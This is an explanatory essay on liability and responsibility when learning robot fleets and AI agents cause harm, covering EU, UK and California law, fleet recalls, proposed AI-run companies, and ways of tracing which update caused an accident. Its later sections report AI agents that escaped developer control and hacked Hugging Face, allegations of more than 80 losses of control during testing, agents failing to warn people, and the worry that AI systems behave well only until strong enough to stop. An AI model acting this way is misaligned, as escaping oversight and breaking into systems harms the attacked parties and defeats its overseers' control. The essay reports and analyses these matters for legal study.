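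The visitor has a stronger claim than the owners of a lost Mars vehicle. She never agreed to the risk and gained nothing from faster deliveries, while the manufacturer and the robots' owners benefited. They can therefore owe her the cost of treatment and her lost wages even if none of them did anything wrong. *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* describes a "consent gap", where nobody has authorised the particular physical action a robot performs. When the hospital agreed to weekly updates, no one there agreed to robots that hesitate before stopping for a kneeling person.

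Compensation alone may not prevent the next accident. If an injury costs 20,000 euros and happens every two years, while proper tests cost 50,000 euros a year, a company that considers only money will skip the tests. Thompson proposes investigating what went wrong and then appointing particular people to watch for defects in the organisation and correct them. He admits it is ironic to address the problem of many hands by involving more people. But if those people fail to do their job, we will know whom to blame next time.

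Thompson also insists that the investigation should name individuals where it can. He criticises the commission on the 11 September 2001 attacks for blaming a "failure of imagination", which gave reformers little idea whose job to change. A useful report would identify who at the robots' manufacturer decided to test the updates separately. The company could then give one engineer the duty to test the combined network and the authority to stop an update.

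### What the machines themselves could take on

The proposals mix up several tasks. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish four responsibility gaps: in culpability (blame), moral accountability and public accountability (both concerned with explaining what happened), and active responsibility (preventing harm). Repairing the harm is a further task, which can fall on someone who is not to blame. The table applies these distinctions to the visitor's injury.

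| Task | What it requires | Could the robots do it today? | Who else could? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept blame | Moral judgement and control | No | The manufacturer, for testing the updates only separately |
| Explain | Records, and the ability to answer questions about them | Partly; they can store data but can't give reasons | The manufacturer, with records from all three sites |
| Repair the harm | Money or practical help | No; they own nothing | The manufacturer and the owners |
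| Prevent a recurrence | The power to change or stop the behaviour | Partly; they can report near misses, but not choose which updates to combine | The engineer in charge of updates; the hospital, by limiting speed |

A group of language-model agents could explain its actions in words, though the explanation might leave out what caused them. It might also control a bank account, but any payment would really come from whoever had funded the account.

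These agents could be most useful in preventing harm, because they can notice a problem and warn one another within minutes. But they may fail to warn the people who could stop it, as happened during the attack on Hugging Face.

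## Legal liability and tracing the cause of harm

The visitor whose wrist the hospital's robot broke can claim compensation without settling who deserves the blame. She needs a law that makes someone pay, and enough evidence to meet its conditions. Her difficulty is that the robot's behaviour combined habits from the hospital, the hotel and the warehouse.

### What the visitor has to prove

Suppose the accident happens in an EU country in 2027, with a robot sold that year. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually known as the new Product Liability Directive, sets the rules for her claim against the manufacturer. She must prove that the robot was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but she doesn't have to show that anyone was careless.

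A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. People are entitled to expect that a delivery robot won't run into someone kneeling around a corner, so the visitor can base her claim on how the finished robot behaved. She doesn't have to work out which habit came from which building. Her claim covers medical bills, lost wages, and pain if national law compensates it. The hospital couldn't use the Directive to claim for a trolley that the robot dented, because only individuals can claim, and not for property they use purely for work.

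Under the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), software is a product, whether it runs inside the robot or on a distant server. According to the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the directive's articles, companies that develop AI systems count as manufacturers. Information, such as an e-book or "the mere source code of software", is not a product. Weights that steer a robot seem to belong with software, since running them can cause damage, but the courts have not yet decided this.

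### Why the manufacturer stays liable after the sale

A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably didn't exist when it put the product on the market. This defence fails if the defect comes from software or updates within the manufacturer's control. A product stays within the manufacturer's control as long as the manufacturer can supply updates, and these robots get new weights every week.

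Courts must also consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. According to the European Union's recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this behaviour causes. The manufacturer of Matthias's galloping robotic pet could therefore have to compensate the child, even if the manufacturer wasn't to blame.

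Another factor is the foreseeable effect of other products used with this one, including through a connection, as in the recitals' example of a smart home. The hotel's robots never came into contact with the hospital's, but through the manufacturer's server they changed how the hospital's robots drove. The manufacturer had set up the server for this purpose, so it would be hard to call that effect unforeseeable.

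The manufacturer could still argue that science wasn't advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. This defence depends on the most advanced knowledge available, regardless of what the company knew. Testing the combined network with a dummy placed behind a corner requires no new science, so the argument should fail here. The argument would have been stronger if the defect were a hidden trait that had spread through filtered training data before researchers described subliminal learning in 2025.

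### Claims against the owners and other companies

The European Union rules also cover the manufacturer of a defective component, and a component can be intangible. However, the hotel only used its robots, and its update was safe on its own. A component's manufacturer is also not liable if the defect is due to the design of the product that contains the component. The hotel is therefore probably not liable under the Directive.

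The visitor could still sue the hospital under ordinary national negligence law, perhaps for not setting a speed limit near corners. The hospital would have counted as the robots' manufacturer if it had retrained them without the original manufacturer's consent, because that status applies to anyone who substantially modifies a product in this way and puts it into service.

When several companies are liable for the same damage, the visitor can claim the full amount from any of them. Suppose her losses come to 20,000 euros, and the robot's camera was also defective. If the camera's manufacturer is bankrupt, the robot's manufacturer owes her the whole 20,000. The hotel's update accounted for 30% of the lost margin, but the robot's manufacturer can't deduct 6,000 euros for that, because a third party's contribution doesn't reduce what it owes her. It may try to recover money from others afterwards,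 so it has more reason than the visitor to find out how much each party contributed.

Someone who publishes learned content as free and open-source software outside any business isn't liable under the Directive, but a company that builds the software into its robots is.

### Evidence and presumptions

The visitor can't examine the robot's weights, and would learn little from them if she could. Once she has shown that her claim is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence it holds, within limits that protect trade secrets. This can include documents the manufacturer has to compile for the case. A court could ask for a readable list of the updates in that week's version, with their test results, instead of a hundred million numbers.

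The European Union rules also let the court presume some facts, unless the manufacturer disproves them.

| Situation | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence | The defect |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent such harm | The defect |
| The product obviously malfunctions in ordinary use | The defect |
| The product is defective, and the harm is typical of that defect | The causal link |
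| Proof is excessively difficult, but the defect or the link is likely | The defect, the link or both |

The last row was written with cases like this in mind, since the recitals list machine learning among the sources of difficulty. The visitor wouldn't have to explain how the network works, or even why it makes her case hard to prove. The second row covers a robot without an operating log, but only if some other law requires a log.

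Another rule might help people injured by other robots in the fleet. According to the recitals, a court may find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. If a court has found version 41 of the weights defective, a hotel guest hit by another robot with version 41 could argue that it belongs to the same series. The recital mentions life-sustaining medical devices, which people expect to be especially safe, so it is uncertain how readily courts would apply it to delivery robots.

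### When and where the European rules apply

The Directive covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. A correction published in May 2026 changed this date from the original 9 December. Older products stay under the 1985 rules.

However, a learning robot may not remain an older product, because the recitals treat a product as newly supplied once an update or continuous learning substantially modifies it. Unless other safety law sets its own threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer didn't foresee in its first risk assessment, and also makes the product more dangerous or dangerous in a new way. A robot sold in 2025 that learned all three habits in 2027 might meet this test. If it did, the ten-year period after which claims normally expire would also restart.

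The EU Product Liability Directive takes effect through national laws, which all 27 member states must have in place by 9 December 2026. Less than four months before the deadline, the law firm Reed Smith's survey *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve states had drafts, with Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands furthest along. Seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no publicly known progress. Northern Ireland must meet the same deadline, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*.

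If the visitor's country is late in implementing the Directive, she generally can't rely on it against a private company. National laws will also differ in places. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude the defence that science couldn't have discovered the defect, while Germany will keep the defence except for genetic engineering.

### One entity for each self-driving vehicle

The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets out a different scheme for road vehicles. Before a vehicle may drive itself, the authorities must authorise it, and a company must become its authorised self-driving entity, responsible for ensuring that it continues to drive safely and legally. A person sitting in the driver's seat can't be prosecuted for how the vehicle drives itself. On journeys without such a person, a licensed operator, which may be the same company, also has duties.

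The scheme avoids the problem of many hands by naming the responsible company before anything goes wrong. If a vehicle learns bad driving behavior from other vehicles, the regulator can deal with that company, which can't reply that the behavior came from elsewhere. But if three car makers license the same driving network and each becomes the responsible company for its own cars, three companies would be responsible for the same flaw in the network's weights.

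The 2024 Act is mainly about safety and criminal responsibility. A 2018 law covers compensation. It makes the vehicle's insurer pay the injured person first, then lets the insurer recover the money from whoever is at fault. In 2025 the government said it planned to bring the 2024 Act fully into force in the second half of 2027. Neither law would cover an indoor delivery robot.

### California's barred defence

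Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, the manufacturer couldn't defend itself by arguing that the robots had taught themselves to wait before stopping. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), someone who developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend a claim by arguing "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm".

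AB 316 would prevent both the hospital and the manufacturer from using a responsibility gap as a defence, because the hospital used the robots and the manufacturer developed them. They could still argue that they couldn't have foreseen the accident, or that someone else was at fault. The visitor would also need a claim, such as negligence or a defective product, and would still have to prove every part of it.

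### Recalling a whole fleet

A regulator can act on dangerous behavior even if nobody sues. In December 2025 Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, recalled 3,067 vehicles because their software could let them drive past a stopped school bus. The school district in Austin, Texas, had reported about 20 such incidents. Even if each had involved a different vehicle, they would have involved fewer than 1% of the fleet. The recall still covered every vehicle with the software, because the defect was in the software they shared.

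An earlier recall shows the reason for this more clearly. In December 2023, two Waymo taxis in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other because both misjudged where it would go as a tow truck pulled it at an odd angle. Waymo recalled 444 vehicles. Its competitor Cruise had recalled 950 in November 2023, after another car threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise taxi, which hit her and dragged her along the road.

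The companies repaired the vehicles with new software, so a fleet recall can take days instead of months. This speed helps only if the new software works, and some of the incidents in Austin happened after Waymo had changed its software once.

A recall also depends on the machines having the same software. If each robot in a fleet had some learned behaviors of its own, the manufacturer would need records of which robots had learned the dangerous one. A recall doesn't compensate the victim, but a European court can consider it when deciding whether a product was defective.

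| Approach | Who answers | What matters | Does it pay the victim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Directive | The manufacturer, and sometimes others | Defect, damage and causal link | Yes |
| UK Act of 2024 | The authorised entity, and sometimes an operator | Whether the vehicle still drives safely and legally | No; the insurer pays under the 2018 law |
| California's AB 316 | Anyone who developed, modified or used the AI | Whatever the underlying claim requires | If that claim succeeds |
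| US vehicle recall | The manufacturer | A safety defect | No |

All of these approaches involve finding a company that controls the software, and none requires anyone to decide whether the robots are one entity or a thousand.

### Counting AI agents through companies

The company responsible for a harm is harder to find when AI agents from several sources work together briefly. *How to Count AIs* opens with a story set in 2030. A user lets an AI assistant speed up their home internet connection. The assistant starts 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model, and sends small open-source models to inspect nearby access points. Three months later, two FBI agents call because the house has been using a defence contractor's network. The small models no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the agent that approved the connection.

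Arbel, Goldstein and Salib distinguish two kinds of identity for AI systems. "Thin" identity connects each AI action to the human or company behind it, much as banks must identify their customers. "Thick" identity sorts AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals, so that a penalty falls on the unit whose behaviour it is meant to change.

They argue that the law needs both, and compare AI agents with the employees of a shop chain. If an employee goes on a killing spree, a law that could punish only the chain would do little to stop him, because the chain can't watch everyone all the time, whereas the employee knows what he is planning. The owner of an AI agent has a similar problem because checking its every decision would defeat the purpose of having an agent.

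Their solution is a new kind of company, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, which humans own and AI systems run. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. It would work as follows:

1. The owners register the A-corp and disclose who they are.
2. They give a managing AI the master key, a secret code that lets it act for the A-corp.
3. The manager gives other AI systems limited permissions, such as spending up to $100.
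4. Banks and other businesses check these permissions before they deal with an agent.
5. If something goes wrong, an investigator follows the permission back to the master key, the A-corp and its owners.

Whatever an AI system does with an A-corp's key counts as the A-corp's act, so it hardly matters how many agents were involved. The A-corp can't plead that an agent exceeded its authority. The assistant and its 17 copies could belong to one A-corp, along with a model from another developer.

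Thick identity is supposed to develop by itself. Whatever their goals, AI agents need money and computing power, and the A-corp would hold both. A manager that gave broad permissions to an agent with different goals could lose these resources, so it would choose agents carefully. A-corps that chose badly would run out of money and disappear. Arbel and colleagues expect the survivors to act like single agents that try to avoid fines. *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) explains that the law could also confiscate an A-corp's assets, because they are listed under its name.

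This part of the argument is a prediction, and competition could take years to eliminate badly run A-corps, which might do a lot of harm in the meantime. Connecting actions to owners requires far fewer assumptions. Companies already use keys with limited permissions for email and bank transfers, and a registry could record which company is responsible for each key even if AI systems never run companies.

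### Objections to companies run by AI

The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki wants to ban businesses run by algorithms because he thinks they would be useful mostly for crime. He also fears they would move to the countries with the weakest rules. Arbel and colleagues reply that governments could require registration for access to American markets and computing power. They don't expect enough people to register voluntarily, so they would require agents to show their credentials in significant transactions and require businesses to check them. A lighter version would apply only to areas such as finance and healthcare.

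Others see no need for a new legal person. According to a summary by the law firm Jones Walker, *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) separates the question of whether something is a legal person from the question of who its conduct is attributed to. The law can attribute an AI system's actions to its developer or user without giving the system any status of its own. This is enough for the delivery robots. The main dispute is whether it is enough for an agent that its owner can't monitor.

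The A-corp might also have too little money to compensate victims. If it holds 5,000 euros and owes a victim 20,000 for an injury, its owners' limited liability leaves 15,000 unpaid. Arbel and colleagues point out that courts can make owners pay when a company has too little capital for its risks, and they would accept stricter rules if experience showed a need for them.

A broader worry is that A-corps could help AI systems accumulate wealth and power, including systems that behave well only until they are strong enough to stop. *How to Count AIs* replies that AI agents will acquire resources anyway, and that the state can tax or seize the resources it can see. Agents that prosper legally would also have more to lose.

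No country is known to have introduced the A-corp. Pearson (2026), in *One AI, two AI, red AI, blue AI*, reports that Argentina's president has offered AI systems a "non-human corporation" in which human shareholders are optional. That would remove the owner the A-corp is meant to lead to. Pearson also cites the historian Yuval Noah Harari's objection that an AI chief executive facing bankruptcy would presumably do anything to avoid it.

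### A signed history of every version

A key can identify who sent an update, but not what the update did. For that, the robots' manufacturer needs records from before the accident. Each week its server could add an entry to a version history with:

- a fingerprint of the new weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one number in the file;
- the updates that went into the new version, each signed with the key of the site that sent it;
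- the test results, and the name of the person who approved the release;
- a fingerprint of the previous entry.

If someone later alters entry 40, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in entry 41. The manufacturer could still rewrite every entry from 40 onwards, so it should also give a copy of each new fingerprint to an outsider, such as its insurer.

Storing the updates is inexpensive for a small network. An update to 100 million weights at 16 bits each takes up 200 megabytes, so the 156 updates that three sites send in a year fill about 31 gigabytes. For a model with a trillion weights, they would fill 312 terabytes. Keeping only the fingerprints would save nearly all of this space, but a fingerprint can't be turned back into an update. If the manufacturer trains new robots on the output of old ones, the history must also include the name of the model that produced the output,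 since a trait can pass from one model to another through data that looks harmless.

The robot itself should record its software version, its speed and what its camera detected. An investigator can then replay the accident with earlier versions until one stops in time. If version 40 stops and version 41 doesn't, version 41 added the last condition needed for the accident. But if the three habits had arrived in different weeks, this search would identify only the last one, although the other two were just as necessary.

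### Removing one contribution

An engineer can test a single site's part in the accident by leaving out its updates, retraining the network and repeating the accident in a simulation. The table shows the result for the robot's original margin of 2 metres and for two smaller margins. The three habits used up 0.8, 0.7 and 0.8 metres of the original margin.

| Original margin | Without the hospital | Without the hotel | Without the warehouse |
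|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 m | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| 1.55 m | Stops | Hits her | Stops |
| 1.40 m | Hits her | Hits her | Hits her |

In the second row, the test clears the hotel, because the other two habits together account for 1.6 metres and would have caused the accident anyway. In the last row, the test seems to clear everyone, so the engineer would have to remove contributions in pairs as well. Three sites have only eight combinations, but 20 have more than a million.

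Real updates don't simply add up like these distances. Once the server had spread the hospital's faster driving, the hotel's robots drove faster too, which changed what they learned next. Leaving out the hospital's updates doesn't remove this indirect influence from the hotel's updates. Training also involves chance, so repeating it once proves little. The evidence is much stronger if the robot hits the visitor when running nine out of ten networks trained with the hospital's updates, but only one out of ten trained without them.

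Testing 3,000 owners one at a time would take 3,000 rounds of training. If a single owner's update were enough to cause the accident, the engineer could find it in about 12 rounds by training on half the remaining updates each time. This shortcut fails if the accident requires updates from both the hospital and the hotel. When the two are in different halves, the robot stops in time whichever half is left out.

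### Updates that nobody can see separately

All these tests require the separate updates, which some privacy methods hide. In secure aggregation, every pair of sites agrees on a secret random number. One site adds it to its update and the other subtracts it, so the secrets cancel in the sum. Suppose the updates to one weight are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7, and the secrets are 5 for the hospital and hotel, 3 for the hospital and warehouse, and 2 for the hotel and warehouse.

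| Site | Update | Secrets | Value sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 0.2 | +5 +3 | 8.2 |
| Hotel | 0.4 | −5 +2 | −2.6 |
| Warehouse | 0.7 | −3 −2 | −4.3 |
| Sum | 1.3 | 0 | 1.3 |

The server gets the correct sum of 1.3 without learning any site's update. (Real systems choose the secrets so that the values sent reveal nothing.) After the accident, the manufacturer has no separate updates to hand over or test.

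One compromise is for each site to keep its own updates and send the server only a signed fingerprint of each. If a court later orders the sites to produce the updates, the investigator can use the fingerprints to check whether anyone has changed the updates, and can also check that the updates add up to the recorded sum. This works only if every site has kept its files. The hotel may not be a party to the case, so the manufacturer should write the duty to keep these files into its contracts.

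Over-the-air computation makes the check less exact because the radio signals add up before they reach the server. If the server received 1.36 and the sites' files add up to 1.3, the difference could be noise, or a site could have sent slightly more than its file shows. With either method, adding up updates in groups of ten sites would narrow the search to ten sites while still hiding each site's update within its group.

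Differential privacy conflicts more deeply with tracing harm. It adds random noise during training so that the result would be almost as likely without any one contributor. A strict setting might allow the probability of any outcome to change by a factor of at most 1.1. If training produces a dangerous network 10% of the time with the hospital's data, it must then do so at least 9% of the time without that data. Removing one contribution will therefore never reveal much about the cause of harm. This makes it reasonable to hold the company that combined the updates responsible for the result.

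Under the European Union rules on evidence, too, the manufacturer bears much of the legal cost of not having the separate updates. It must disclose only the evidence it has, so it doesn't break this duty if the updates never reached it. But the visitor doesn't need the updates to prove that the robot was unsafe, while the manufacturer does need them to recover money from anyone else.

### The lawsuits over the July 2026 attack

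The attack on Hugging Face left enough records to identify its source. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face's investigators recovered records of about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July. OpenAI has confirmed that its models were involved. No court is known to have held anyone liable. Two civil suits in San Francisco seek to hold OpenAI responsible, and both name the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC as defendants.

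Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit group, filed the first lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack on 29 September. "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents," the group argues, as quoted in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026). It asks the court to stop the agents from hacking again (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

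*Bot Mutiny* describes LASST's argument that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law, which forbids knowingly accessing a computer, or causing someone to access it, without permission. LASST cites AB 316 to stop OpenAI from blaming the agents. Even if this works, LASST must still show that OpenAI acted knowingly. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* summarises LASST's claim that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control and failed to rein them in. OpenAI may also dispute whether AB 316 applies, because the law refers to harm "to the plaintiff" and the agents attacked Hugging Face, not LASST.

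California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, filed the second suit on 16 November, accusing OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law. His office argues that these laws are not new, even if the technology is, according to *California kiện OpenAI vì cáo buộc vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a Vietnamese news report in An ninh Thủ đô. The case concerns OpenAI's own decisions, mainly its alleged choice to test dangerous models in an insecure environment, so the state doesn't have to prove what any agent intended.

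The complaint covers more than the July attack. IBTimes UK reports that, according to the state, OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had made only 27 of these incidents public. In one case in September, OpenAI allegedly detected an escape within minutes, but the training run continued for two more hours. The court has not yet tested these claims.

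California wants a court order against OpenAI and penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for every violation it proves. The total would depend on what the court counts as one violation. The table shows some possible totals for the two defendants combined.

| What counts as one violation | Number | Total penalties |
|---|---|---|
| The attack on Hugging Face as a whole | 1 | $5,000 |
| Each loss of control | 80 | $400,000 |
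| Each agent that took part in the attack | 700 | $3.5 million |
| Each recorded action in the attack | 17,600 | $88 million |

These are only illustrations, and a court might choose another unit, such as each misleading statement to the public. Even the largest total would be small for a company of OpenAI's size, so an order restricting how it tests its models could matter more than the fine.
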